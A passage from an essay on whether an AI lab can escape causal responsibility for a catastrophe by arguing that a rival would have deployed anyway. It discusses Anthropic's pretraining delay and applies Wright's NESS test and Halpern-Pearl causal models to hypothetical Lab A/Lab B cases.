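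Distillation may at the same time make premise 2 easier to defend. A model trained to imitate Lab A's system could pick up its faults as well as its abilities, so Lab B's catastrophe would be more likely to resemble Lab A's. Closer copying therefore strengthens Lab A's argument that Lab B's system would have done the same damage, but makes it harder to argue that Lab B would have had such a system without Lab A.

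*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses this dependence to argue for slowing down. It argues that a purely American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. The paper does not estimate how much China would slow, and it proposes regulating all the American labs. If only one lab held back, the others' models would still be available to copy.

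The leading lab can also give its rivals reasons to hurry. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies state that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. This supports a high value of q, since Lab B is under that pressure too, but part of the pressure comes from Lab A. Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar point in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, where he concludes from Amodei's admission that being ahead accelerates the field that Anthropic's racing induces others to race. He accepts that it also induces them to copy Anthropic's safety practices, but considers those practices woefully inadequate.

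If one lab's racing encourages others to race, its restraint might encourage them to hold back. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a pause in which one lab stops its research on new capabilities, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes if no one follows. A lab considering this can't treat q as fixed, because the pause is partly an attempt to lower it. Irving admits that the lab would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether others were responding, and that companies tend not to act on such evidence. The attempt may well fail, but a lab that has never tried has less reason to assert that its rivals would carry on regardless.

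### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026 Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights against theft and improve its alignment, that no incident had prompted the decision, and that Amodei was prepared to extend the delay. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

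Lifland's estimate is much smaller. In the AI Futures Project's modelling, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. This seems to support the claim that one company's restraint hardly matters, and people will probably cite it as evidence for that.

The estimate is based on the assumption that Anthropic delays only the pretraining run and continues its other research. Its researchers could then keep improving their methods with the models they already have, and presumably make up most of the lost time. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two extremes for a lab that stops larger training runs and later resumes, and predicts a result somewhere between them. The lab might catch up completely, or resume at its old rate and stay behind by the full length of the pause. Two to three days is about 5% to 7% of the forty-two-day pause, so the AI Futures Project's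 figure is close to the first extreme. Lifland himself thinks the figure is slightly too low.

Any figure this precise warrants caution. When the project revised its forecasting model a year earlier, its prediction for the full automation of coding moved by three to five years, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). A comparison of two runs of one model, with and without a delay, should be steadier than the forecast date, but it still depends on how the modellers think research turns into progress. The figure also depends on the delay being real. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway.

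Lifland's estimate of two to three days is hard to read as a measure of replaceability, given his other figures. Anthropic also said that, as an experiment, it would wait fourteen days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later ones. Lifland predicts that such a wait, if kept up throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development, would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. On these estimates, a fourteen-day restriction on research would delay automation several times as long as a six-week delay in pretraining would. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of sixty to ninety days, for which Lifland's corresponding estimates are about two months and three and a half to five months.

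So the pretraining delay has a small effect largely because Anthropic's own research continues. A lab's ability to make up its own lost time doesn't show that a rival would have taken its place. Lab A would also have had to withhold a finished system, which Anthropic did not do.

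## Does the NESS test (necessary element of a sufficient set) make a replaceable developer a cause?

Suppose Lab A can prove that Lab B would have deployed within days and that Lab B's system would have done the same damage. Lab A was then not a cause under the but-for test, but these facts have no bearing on whether it was a cause under the NESS test. Under NESS, an act is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually held and were together enough to bring about the outcome, and the rest of the set would not have been enough without it. Richard Wright, the test's main defender, reports that academics now generally accept it (Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*), though it has some determined critics.

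### Where the test came from

The idea goes back to David Hume, who argued in the eighteenth century that we never directly see one thing cause another, only that events of one kind regularly follow events of another. As Wright and Puppe recount in *Causation*, Arthur Schopenhauer and John Stuart Mill improved on this by replacing Hume's single cause with a set of conditions. For example, striking a match lights it only if the match is dry and oxygen is present. Mill also noticed that different sets of conditions may each be enough for the same effect.

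In 1959 the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré turned this into a test for lawyers. J. L. Mackie proposed a very similar one in 1965. He called a cause an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. Suppose a short circuit burned down a house. The short circuit was not enough by itself, because the fire also needed something flammable nearby, but that material would not have caught fire without the short circuit. Together they were enough, although houses also burn down in other ways. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, point out that Mackie would not count something as a cause if another sufficient cause was present, whereas Wright would.

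Wright developed the test in articles of 1985 and 1988. *Once More into the Bramble Bush* (Wright 2001) explains how he changed Hart and Honoré's version. They had assumed that a cause must be either necessary for the outcome or enough to produce it without any competing cause, and Wright dropped this assumption. They had also refused to apply the test when one person merely gives another a reason or an opportunity to act. Wright rejects this restriction because he thinks it confuses causing something with being responsible for it.

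Stated formally, an act c caused an outcome e if and only if there is a set S of conditions, including c, such that:

1. every condition in S actually held;
2. S was sufficient for e;
3. S without c was not sufficient for e.

Condition 3 excludes irrelevant facts. If the person who started a fire had a pink ribbon in her hair, we can add the ribbon to a sufficient set, but the set is still sufficient without it.

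Fumerton and Kress showed that the NESS test can count an irrelevant fact as a cause. Let N be all the conditions that together produced a fire, and suppose that the house's owner was wearing a blue shirt. Then it is true that either he was not wearing a blue shirt or N held. That fact alone does not guarantee a fire, but together with the shirt it does, so the shirt becomes a necessary element of a sufficient set. They would exclude any set with a member that contains N in this way. Wright responded by rewording his test to require that an act be necessary for the set's sufficiency, and not just a necessary element of the set.

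### Applying the test to the labs

In the simultaneous case, let S contain Lab A's deployment and the background conditions its system needed, perhaps that the power grid it attacked was connected to the internet and that nobody switched the system off in time. All of this was true, and together it was enough for the catastrophe. Without the deployment, the rest of S was not enough, so Lab A was a cause. A similar set containing Lab B's deployment makes Lab B a cause too. Wright treats the two merging fires in *Kingston* the same way.

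We can leave Lab B's deployment out of S even though Lab B did deploy, because leaving a fact out of S does not mean pretending that it was false. Similarly, you can check that the notes in your wallet cover a bill without pretending that the coins aren't there. Lab B's plans matter to the but-for test because that test requires us to imagine a world in which Lab A held back. For the NESS test, we only need to ask whether certain facts about the actual world were enough.

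In the standby case, Lab B never deployed, so the sufficient set can't include a deployment by Lab B. The set needs Lab A's deployment to be sufficient, so Lab A was a cause under the NESS test.

Late preemption is harder for the NESS test, because Lab B also deployed a dangerous system and nobody switched it off. Those facts seem as sufficient for the catastrophe as the facts about Lab A. If they are, the test counts Lab B as a cause even though its system did no damage.

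### The poisoned tea

Wright illustrates this difficulty with a murder. Bob puts a deadly poison with no antidote in Mary's tea, which she is certain to drink within minutes. Before she drinks it, Dave shoots her dead. Dave, not Bob, obviously killed Mary. But Bob's act seems to belong to a sufficient set, because once the poison was in the cup, Mary was bound to die soon.

Wright replies that a set is sufficient, in his sense, only if every step in the relevant causal process took place. To die of poison, Mary had to drink the tea and stay alive until the poison worked, and she did neither. To die of a gunshot, she had to be alive when a bullet hit a vital organ, and she was. The answer is the same even if the poison would have killed her at the same moment as the bullet. That is an advantage over describing the death by its exact time, which would not distinguish Bob from Dave in that case.

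The same reply applies to Lab B in late preemption. Lab B's system had to reach a running power grid to bring it down. Lab A's system had already brought the grid down, so that step was missing.

Wright (2011), in *The NESS Account of Natural Causation*, calls a set of conditions causally sufficient if it contains everything that a causal law requires. A causal law lists conditions that bring about an effect whenever they all hold, regardless of anything else, and it has a direction, from cause to effect. Beckers (2020) quotes Wright's explanation in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*.

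### What does "sufficient" mean?

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern thinks this reply needs a definition of "sufficient" to work. In the version of the story in his *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), the victim has already drunk the poisoned tea when the shot kills her. Wright would add to the set the condition that she was alive when the poison took effect. Halpern answers that this makes the set no more sufficient for death than before. If she was alive at that point, the poison killed her, and if she wasn't, she was already dead. He also asks where the list of conditions should end, and whether it must include that she wasn't immune to the poison and that nobody gave her an antidote.

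Fumerton and Kress make a similar objection with one of Wright's own examples. A collapsed bridge blocks a river and stops a ship from reaching port. A second bridge further up the river has also collapsed. Wright says the second collapse did not cause the delay, because the ship never got that far. But no ship can pass a blocked channel, so one can deduce from the second collapse and the ship's position below it that the ship would not arrive. So if "sufficient" means only that the outcome follows from the facts and the laws of nature, the second collapse was a cause.

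This reasoning also makes Lab B a cause of the catastrophe in the standby case, merely because it was waiting. Lab B did not deploy, but it really was ready to. Suppose that Lab A's system was dangerous and that Lab B would have released one like it if Lab A had held back. Together, these facts guarantee a catastrophe whatever Lab A decides. Without Lab B's readiness, the danger of Lab A's system would not guarantee one, since Lab A might have held back.

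To avoid such results, Wright needs to say that the second bridge was not *causally* sufficient for the delay. Fumerton and Kress accept that causal sufficiency differs from other kinds of sufficiency. For example, a falling barometer lets us predict a storm but does not cause it. But they doubt that anyone can explain the difference without already relying on the idea of causation. If no one can, the test comes close to defining causation in terms of itself.

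I think this is a serious problem for a philosopher who wants to define causation in non-causal terms, but a much smaller one for an investigator. Someone who knows in general how AI systems can bring down power grids can still ask which system brought one down on this occasion. The logs might show that Lab B's system never reached the grid. Fumerton and Kress themselves allow that the test could be useful even if it takes causal sufficiency for granted.

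The dispute doesn't help Lab A either, because it concerns whether Lab B was also a cause. Lab A's deployment passes the test on either reading of "sufficient". The legal philosopher Michael Moore goes further and rejects "generalist" accounts of causation, which explain particular causes by general laws. Wright (2024) replies in *Moore on Causation and Responsibility* that Moore relies too much on his own intuitions.

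### Systems that fail by chance

Fumerton and Kress have another objection that would help Lab A if it succeeded. Someone plants a bomb that explodes when a radioactive element decays. The element might have lasted two thousand years, but it decays after five minutes and the bomb destroys the house. If the decay was pure chance, planting the bomb did not guarantee the explosion, so it seems to belong to no sufficient set. The but-for test correctly identifies the planting as a cause. But suppose a neighbour had also planted an ordinary bomb that would have gone off ten minutes later. Then the first bomber does not seem to be a cause under either test.

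Lab A's system may have had only a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If that figure only reflects people's ignorance, there was still a sufficient set, even though nobody could have listed it beforehand. If real chance was involved, one can add its result to the set. In the bomb example, the decay happened before the explosion, and the decay and the planted bomb were together enough to destroy the house. Likewise, if a system used random numbers to choose its actions, those numbers can go into S. This answer fails only if chance enters at the last step, so that nothing beforehand settled whether the harm would follow.

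### Formal versions

Several researchers have tried to make "sufficient" precise with structural causal models, which consist of variables and equations that show how each variable depends on the others. Wright himself is sceptical of such models, according to Beckers. For late preemption, let A and B be 1 if the labs deploy and 0 if they don't. Let HA and HB be 1 if Lab A's or Lab B's system does the damage, and let C be 1 if there is a catastrophe. The equations are:

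- HA = A
- HB = B and not HA
- C = HA or HB

Halpern calls a set strongly sufficient if it guarantees the outcome whatever the background circumstances, and still does so when we add any other facts that actually held. In this model, Lab B's deployment guarantees a catastrophe, because its system does the damage if Lab A's doesn't. But if we add the fact that Lab B's system did no damage, the catastrophe no longer follows, since Lab A might not have deployed. Lab B's deployment is therefore not a cause under this test. Lab A's deployment still guarantees the catastrophe when we add the other facts, so it counts as a cause.

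Halpern noticed that his requirement of a guarantee in all circumstances might be too strict. If bad weather could have cancelled an election, no set of votes guarantees a winner, so no vote would count as a cause of the victory. He therefore suggested considering only some circumstances, which the modeller must choose.

Beckers found a different fault in Halpern's definition. Suppose Lab A holds back, Lab B deploys, and Lab B's system causes the catastrophe. If the model includes a fixed rule that Lab B deploys whenever Lab A does not, a catastrophe occurs whether or not Lab A deploys. The empty set is then sufficient for the catastrophe, so Halpern's definition does not count Lab B's deployment as a cause, even though there would have been no catastrophe without it. Adding a variable for whether Lab B is ready to deploy avoids this result, because the catastrophe is then no longer inevitable.

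In Beckers's version of NESS, an act directly causes an outcome if it is a necessary element of a set that is sufficient for that outcome in a single equation, and a chain of direct causes also counts as causation. This gives the desired answers in all three forms of the example, but it also has the strange consequence that Lab A causes the catastrophe by holding back, because its restraint causes Lab B to deploy and Lab B's deployment causes the catastrophe. Hart and Honoré could have replied that Lab A only gave Lab B an opportunity. Wright gave up that reply, so he would have to say that Lab A was a cause but did nothing wrong.

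To avoid this, Beckers adds a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, and calls the result Counterfactual NESS. To be a cause, an act must lead to the outcome by some route, and the alternative to the act must not lead there by the same route or part of it. In the standby case, Lab A's deployment is a cause because it leads straight to the catastrophe, while holding back would lead there only through Lab B's deployment. If Lab A holds back, its restraint is not a cause, because deploying would have led to the catastrophe by part of the same route, without the step through Lab B.

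| Who was a cause? | Facts that guarantee the outcome | Wright's completed steps | Halpern | Beckers's Counterfactual NESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous case | Labs A and B | Labs A and B | Labs A and B | Labs A and B |
| Late preemption | Labs A and B | Lab A | Lab A | Lab A |
| Standby case | Lab A, and Lab B by being ready | Lab A | Lab A | Lab A |
| Lab A holds back and Lab B deploys | Lab B, and Lab A by holding back | Lab B, and Lab A by holding back | Lab B, but only if its readiness is a variable | Lab B |

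Counterfactual NESS gives the most natural answer in every row, but only if the model contains the right variables. Without HA and HB, late preemption has the same equation as the simultaneous case, C = A or B, and both labs count as causes. Lab A's lawyers might prefer an even simpler model of the standby case, with one variable for whether *some* lab deploys a dangerous system. That variable is 1 whatever Lab A does, so Lab A doesn't count as a cause. Their model is objectionable because it omits whose system did the damage, a fact investigators can discover.

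Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, denies that it is circular to define causes with equations that already contain causal information. The equations describe what would happen if someone changed a variable, and the definition uses them to identify what caused a particular event. He considers it an advantage that people who disagree about a cause have to argue about which model is better.

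### Very small contributions

Wright dropped Hart and Honoré's assumption because of cases like *Warren v. Parkhurst*, in which twenty-six mills polluted a creek. Suppose again that twenty mills would have been enough to ruin it. No single mill was necessary or sufficient. But any mill and nineteen of the others form a sufficient set, and those nineteen would not be enough without it, so each mill was a cause under the NESS test.

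The argument also works for unequal shares. Suppose that a power grid fails when AI agents send it fifteen million requests a minute. Lab A's agents send fifteen million and Lab B's send eleven million. Lab B's traffic is neither necessary for the failure nor enough to cause it alone. But Lab A's agents send *at least* four million, and those four million plus Lab B's eleven million are a sufficient set. Lab B's traffic is a necessary element of that set, so Lab B is a cause. By the same reasoning, a lab whose agents send a single request is a cause too.

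Wright insists that "at least four million" accurately describes what happened and is not a verbal trick. Jane Stapleton, another legal scholar, proposed a rival test that would exclude Lab B. It involves removing factors one at a time until removing the next one would prevent the harm. Removing Lab B's traffic never prevents the harm, because Lab A's traffic is enough to cause it and, once Lab A's traffic is removed, Lab B's is too little to cause it alone. Wright considers that result plainly wrong, since Lab B's requests were part of the traffic that brought down the grid. His argument is the stronger one, but it depends on dividing Lab A's traffic into parts. It would be harder to apply if Lab A had made one indivisible contribution, such as publishing a password.

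Timing also affects whether a developer counts as a cause under NESS. Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022), in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, developed a version of NESS for automated agents and illustrated it with two factories that pollute a village's water. Either factory's waste is enough to make the water untreatable. If both start production together, both are causes. If one starts a few hours later, when the water is already untreatable, only the earlier one is. By the same reasoning, a lab that adds to a flood of traffic before the grid fails can be a cause of the failure, but one that joins in afterwards is not.

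### Two labs that skip a test

Omissions create further difficulties. Fumerton and Kress describe a railway switchman who fails to pull a switch, so that two trains collide. The collision also required that nobody was supervising him closely, and Bill Gates was not supervising him, so under the test Gates's absence was a cause too. They find this tolerable, because causation matters in law only for people who did something wrong, and Gates had no duty to watch the switchman.

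A harder case arises when two parties both fail in a duty. Suppose that Lab A's and Lab B's systems are dangerous only in combination. The danger would have come to light only if each lab had run an alignment test on its own system and they had compared the results. Neither did. Each lab can say that its own test would have been useless without the other's, and the but-for test clears them both. (If either lab's test would have been enough to reveal the danger, each failure would have been necessary for the catastrophe, and the but-for test would count both as causes.)

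Hart and Honoré discussed a similar example, in which two people must each turn off a switch to prevent a fire and neither does. They counted both failures as causes, and Wright agrees. Either lab's failure to test was enough to keep the danger hidden.

Beckers points out that Baldwin and Neufeld's 2004 formalisation of NESS gives inconsistent answers in this case. If we write that the danger comes to light when Lab A tests *and* Lab B tests, their definition counts neither lab's failure to test as a cause. If we write that it stays hidden when Lab A does not test *or* Lab B does not test, their definition counts both failures. The two sentences mean the same thing, so choosing between them should not change the answer. Beckers's version counts both failures either way.

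Suppose Lab A supplies its system to Lab B with an alignment test that does not work, and Lab B deploys the system without trying the test. This resembles the case of a rental car with broken brakes whose driver never pressed the pedal. Courts have held in similar cases that failing to provide a safeguard did not cause the harm if nobody would have used the safeguard. One such case involved a hotel with no fire escape and a guest who never looked for one. Wright agrees, and considers the driver's failure to brake a cause but not the company's failure to repair the brakes.

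In 1985 Wright explained this by saying that defective brakes have an effect only if someone tries to use them. The legal scholar David Fischer objected that the reverse is equally true, since failing to press the pedal has an effect only if the brakes work. He concluded that facts alone cannot settle such cases and that courts decide them on policy grounds. Fumerton and Kress think that most of Wright's critics have missed their target, but they call Fischer's remarks on double omissions "telling".

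Wright answered in 2001 that braking happens in a certain order, and the condition of the brakes matters only after the driver presses the pedal. If nobody presses it, the process stops before that point, so the failure to press the pedal is a cause and the defect is not. The two switches work independently of each other, so both failures are causes. If the labs are like the braking case, Lab B's failure to run the test would be a cause, and Lab A's failure to supply a working one would not.

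One can build this order into a model by adding a variable for whether the brakes fail when the driver presses the pedal. The driver never pressed it, so no such failure occurred, and the defect does not count as a cause. But Fischer could instead add a variable for whether working brakes go unused. That did not occur either, because the brakes did not work, and on this model the driver does not count as a cause. Wright's variable, the first, is the better choice because brakes failing under a driver's foot is a physical event, while "working brakes going unused" only describes nothing happening. Many safeguards in AI development are less like brakes, however, because their steps may have no fixed order, as when two labs must each approve a shutdown and either can go first.

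The reason for an omission can also change the answer. Wright makes an exception for people who don't try a safeguard because they know it is missing or broken. If Lab B skipped the test because it knew Lab A's test was worthless, a working test from Lab A would have made a difference, so Lab A's failure to supply one was a cause.

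## How do Halpern and Pearl's causal models treat a rival who was ready to deploy?

In the standby case, the but-for test clears Lab A because Lab B would have deployed if Lab A had held back. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl count an act as a cause if the outcome depends on it once we hold certain other variables fixed. Here, we can hold fixed the fact that Lab B did not deploy. If Lab A had also held back, there would have been no catastrophe, so Lab A counts as a cause. The definition has to limit which variables we may hold fixed and at what values, since otherwise we could make almost anything a cause, but it is hard to say what those limits should be.

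Halpern and Pearl published the definition in *Causes and Explanations* in 2001 and updated it in the 2005 journal version. Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) made it simpler and stricter. Under all three versions, Lab A is a cause in the standby case, but the versions differ on the simultaneous case.

### Variables, equations and interventions

A structural causal model of the standby case needs only A, B and C, which show as before whether Lab A deploys, whether Lab B does and whether there is a catastrophe (1 for yes, 0 for no). Two equations connect them:

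- B = 1 − A
- C = max(A, B)

The first means that Lab B deploys exactly when Lab A does not. In the second, "max" means the larger of two values, so C is 1 if either lab deploys.

Lab A's decision depends on factors outside these equations, such as its finances or its fear of Lab B. The modeller puts these factors into background variables, called exogenous variables, which can also include anything else the modeller takes for granted, such as the power grid being online. The values of the exogenous variables make up the context. A, B and C are endogenous, which means the model determines their values once the context is given. Only endogenous variables can be causes or effects, so nothing the modeller leaves in the background can be a cause.

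An equation works in one direction, like an instruction in a computer program. Halpern and Hitchcock give the example of a barometer in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011). Lower air pressure lowers the reading, but changing the reading doesn't affect the air pressure.

An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations alone. If we set A to 0, written A ← 0, the first equation makes B equal 1 and the second makes C equal 1. This is the but-for test, and by it Lab A is not a cause of C. If we set both A and B to 0, then C is 0. Setting B to 0 overrides Lab B's equation, which means supposing that something outside the model, perhaps a veto from Lab B's board, kept Lab B from deploying.

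### The three conditions

Let M be the model and u the context. X is the suspected cause, which may be one variable or several, and x is its actual value. The outcome is φ. The notation (M, u) ⊨ φ means that φ is true in that model and context, and [Y ← y]φ means that φ would be true if we set Y to y. In the original version, X = x is a cause of φ if it meets these conditions:

- AC1: (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ. The suspected cause and the outcome both happened.
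- AC2(a): we can divide the endogenous variables into two groups, Z and W, with X in Z, and find values x′ and w such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ. With W set to w, changing X would have prevented the outcome.
- AC2(b): (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W ← w, Z′ ← z*]φ for every subset Z′ of Z, where z* stands for actual values. With W set to w and X left as it was, the outcome still happens, even if we return any of the variables in Z to their actual values.
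- AC3: no smaller part of X meets AC1 and AC2.

The setting W ← w is called the contingency. AC2(a) is the but-for test under a contingency, and AC2(b) rules out contingencies that would interfere with how the outcome actually came about. AC3 excludes irrelevant additions to a cause. Without it, if Lab A's deployment was a cause, its deployment together with an unrelated event would also count as a cause.

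In 2003 Mark Hopkins and Pearl found a case that the original version gets wrong. A prisoner dies if one man loads a gun and a second man fires it, or if a third man fires his own gun. The first man loads, the second doesn't fire, and the third shoots and kills the prisoner. Loading the unfired gun did not cause the death, but it qualifies as a cause under the original version because the death would depend on it if the second man fired and the third did not.

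The updated version excludes this by strengthening AC2(b). The outcome must still happen even if we apply only part of the contingency, so the condition must hold for every subset W′ of W as well as every subset Z′ of Z. If we stop the third man but leave the second man as he was, the prisoner lives, so loading the gun was not a cause.

In Halpern's modified version, the contingency may hold the variables in W only at the values they actually had. AC2(b) then follows automatically and can be dropped. His reason for the restriction is that when people explain why one stone broke the bottle and another did not, they point to what actually happened, which is that one stone hit it and the other didn't. He proved that every but-for cause is also a cause under all three versions, which can also count causes that the but-for test misses.

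### Solving the standby case

In the standby case, A = 1, B = 0 and C = 1. To test whether Lab A's deployment caused C = 1, we put B in W and hold it at 0.

- AC1 holds, because Lab A deployed and there was a catastrophe.
- AC2(a) holds. With B at 0, setting A to 0 gives C = max(0, 0) = 0.
- AC2(b) holds. With A at 1 and B at 0, C is 1.
- AC3 holds, because a single variable has no smaller part to test.

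B's actual value was zero, so every version allows this contingency, and Lab A is a cause under all of them. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) reaches the same result for a case with the same values.

Lab B's not deploying was not a cause, since C would also have been 1 if Lab B had deployed too. To test whether its readiness was a cause, we can add a variable R, which is 1 if Lab B is ready, and let B be 1 only if R = 1 and A = 0. Given that Lab A deployed, the catastrophe would have happened even if R had been 0. The catastrophe does depend on R under the contingency that Lab A holds back, but only because Lab B would then deploy. If we return B to its actual value of 0, as AC2(b) requires, the catastrophe no longer happens, even though Lab B was ready. So Lab B's readiness was not a cause either. The NESS test gives this result only with a suitable account of what "sufficient" means.

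### Solving late preemption

Here both labs deploy, and the model is the one from the discussion of the NESS test, where HA and HB show whose system does the damage:

- HA = A
- HB = 1 only if B = 1 and HA = 0
- C = max(HA, HB)

The actual values are A = 1, B = 1, HA = 1, HB = 0 and C = 1. For Lab A, we hold HB at 0:

- AC1 holds, because A = 1 and C = 1.
- AC2(a) holds. Setting A to 0 makes HA equal 0, and HB stays at 0, so C is 0.
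- AC2(b) holds. With A at 1 and HB at 0, C is 1.
- AC3 holds, as before.

It may seem odd to imagine that Lab A held back and Lab B's system ran but did no damage. Halpern and Pearl discuss two fires that approach a house, the first of which burns it down, and they give a more natural way to picture the second doing no damage. If firefighters had arrived after the first fire but before the second, the house would have survived without the first fire. Similarly, an engineer might have shut down Lab B's system shortly before it reached the grid.

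Lab B does not meet the conditions for being a cause under any of the three versions. Under the modified version, setting B to 0 would have to prevent the catastrophe while some set of variables is held at its actual values. No set works, because Lab A's system does the damage whatever Lab B does. The two earlier versions also allow the contingency that Lab A holds back. With A at 0, the catastrophe depends on B, so AC2(a) holds. But AC2(b) also requires the catastrophe to occur when B is 1 and HB is set back to its actual value of 0, and it does not occur then because HA and HB are both 0. No other contingency satisfies both conditions.

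### Solving the simultaneous case

The simultaneous case has a single equation, C = max(A, B), with A, B and C all equal to 1. Under the original and updated versions of the definition, we can consider the contingency in which Lab B does not deploy. If B is 0, C is 1 if Lab A deploys and 0 if it doesn't, so Lab A is a cause. Lab B is a cause by the same reasoning.

The modified version does not allow this contingency, because Lab B did deploy. Changing either deployment while holding the other at 1 does not prevent the catastrophe, but changing both does. The cause is therefore the pair of deployments, A = 1 and B = 1 together, and Halpern calls each deployment part of a cause.

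| | Original and updated versions | Modified version |
|---|---|---|
| Standby case | Lab A | Lab A |
| Late preemption | Lab A | Lab A |
| Late preemption without HA and HB | Lab A and Lab B, each a cause | The pair, with each lab a part |
| Simultaneous case | Lab A and Lab B, each a cause | The pair, with each lab a part |

Lab A would gain little by insisting that it was only part of a cause. Halpern writes that what we ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes in his modified version. He considers the distinction useful because it separates a fire that either of two matches would have started from one that needed both. When both are needed, each match is a cause in its own right.

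### Who chooses the variables?

As with Counterfactual NESS, a model that leaves out HA and HB counts Lab B as a cause in late preemption, or part of one, although its system did nothing. Halpern and Hitchcock argue that, in general, a model can show that one act and not another was the cause only if it contains a variable whose value depends on which act was the cause. They compare this with the evidence in a shooting, where the side on which the bullet entered may show who fired it. In the labs' case, the evidence would be records of which system reached the grid while the grid was still working.

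A quicker way to get the right answer is to give C three values: no catastrophe, a catastrophe resulting from Lab A's system, and a catastrophe resulting from Lab B's. Halpern says that using the same device in the bottle example "borders on cheating", because we must already know the cause to apply the words "as a result of".

Adding a variable can also distort the result. Suppose that in the simultaneous case Lab A's lawyers add a variable S, which is 1 if Lab A's system brings about the catastrophe on its own. S is 1 only if A = 1 and B = 0, and C = max(B, S). Every equation is correct. Since both labs deployed, S was 0. If we hold S at 0 and set B to 0, there is no catastrophe, so Lab B is a cause. Changing A doesn't prevent the catastrophe while B is 1, and the pair fails AC3 because Lab B meets the conditions alone, so in this model Lab A is not even part of a cause.

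Halpern defends a model like this for a forest fire that lightning and a dropped match start together. He thinks it suits someone who only wants to know whether the lightning was a cause. But he also shows that if the model has a separate variable for each way the fire could have started (the match alone, the lightning alone, or both together), the lightning and the match are each a full cause, even under the modified version. The same change would make Lab A a cause again. So depending on the model, Lab A can be part of a cause, no cause, or a full cause of the same catastrophe.

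Someone therefore has to choose between the models, and neither lab should do so alone. Halpern and Hitchcock imagine opposing lawyers, each of whom must be able to justify a model and say what is wrong with the other side's. They consider the choice of variables partly subjective, though there are reasons for and against a particular choice. Once someone has chosen the variables, the equations are objectively right or wrong, because they describe what would happen under interventions.

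One reason is stability. A lawyer can fairly object to stopping at a convenient point if the answer keeps switching as the modeller adds variables, but if the answer settles, that is a strong reason to accept the model at which it settled. The model with S fails this test, because adding the matching variables for Lab B alone and for both labs reverses the answer. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that adding steps along an existing route from cause to effect makes no difference, whereas adding a variable that creates a new route may. HB creates one by letting Lab A's deployment affect what Lab B's system does. In 2011 nobody had worked out in general when the answers settle.

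A second reason is that a variable can exclude possibilities. Suppose a model has a variable for whose system did the damage, with only the values "Lab A's" and "Lab B's". The model cannot represent the case where neither system did any damage, so no intervention on Lab A could prevent the catastrophe. For events at different times, Halpern and Hitchcock recommend using separate variables instead of arguing about whether a delayed fire would have been the same fire. If Lab A's catastrophe came in March and Lab B's would have come in September, one variable can record whether there was a catastrophe by March and another whether there was one by September. Lab A's deployment was then a but-for cause of the first. To show that it also caused the second, we need to hold Lab B's part fixed.

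A court or an inquiry could apply these rules by letting each lab propose variables, admitting any that are well defined and open to proof, and checking whether the answer holds in the combined model. Halpern and Pearl call the choice between models "the right arena" for such disputes. That is persuasive when one side has left out a fact, such as whether Lab B's system ever reached the grid. It is less persuasive for the model with S, because the labs could agree about every event and equation and still disagree about whether the model should contain one variable or three.

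### Cases with the same equations

A deeper objection is that even a complete and correct set of equations may not determine what caused what. In *Structural Equations and Causation* (2007), Hall argued that the standard approaches fail to distinguish a system's default state from departures from it. Hitchcock based the following example on a related problem raised by the philosopher Eric Hiddleston. An assassin decides at the last minute not to poison someone's coffee. A bodyguard, knowing nothing of this, adds an antidote, and the victim survives. The antidote doesn't seem to be a cause of the survival, because there was no poison. But the victim survives if there is no poison or if there is an antidote, and both were true. The simultaneous case has the same equation, and there both labs do seem to be causes.

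The original and updated versions make the antidote a cause, since survival would depend on it if the assassin added poison. The modified version makes it only part of a cause, along with the absence of poison. Halpern finds this "not so unreasonable". But Lab A's deployment is also only part of a cause in the simultaneous case, so anyone who holds Lab A to account on that basis needs a further reason to treat the bodyguard differently.

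A variation on the example raises a harder problem for the standby case. Now the assassin adds poison only because the bodyguard has added an antidote, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. Let G be 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote and N be 1 if there is no poison. Then N = 1 − G, and the victim survives if max(G, N) is 1. These are the equations of the standby case, with the antidote in place of Lab A's deployment and the absence of poison in place of Lab B's. Under all three versions of the definition, the antidote is a cause of the survival. Halpern finds this counterintuitive, because the antidote only neutralised a threat that it had provoked.

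Halpern's reply, developed with Hitchcock, ranks situations by how normal they are. AC2(a) then allows an imagined situation only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. This removes the first coffee case, since poisoned coffee with no antidote does not meet this condition. In the second case, Halpern rejects the imagined situation because the assassin adds poison even though the bodyguard adds nothing, which contradicts the story.

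Lab A could use this reply in its own defense. To show that Lab A was a cause, we had to imagine that it held back and that Lab B, though ready, still did not deploy. That contradicts the story just as much. If contradicting the story is enough to exclude a situation, Lab A was not a cause in the standby case, and the "someone else" argument succeeds against the extended definition.

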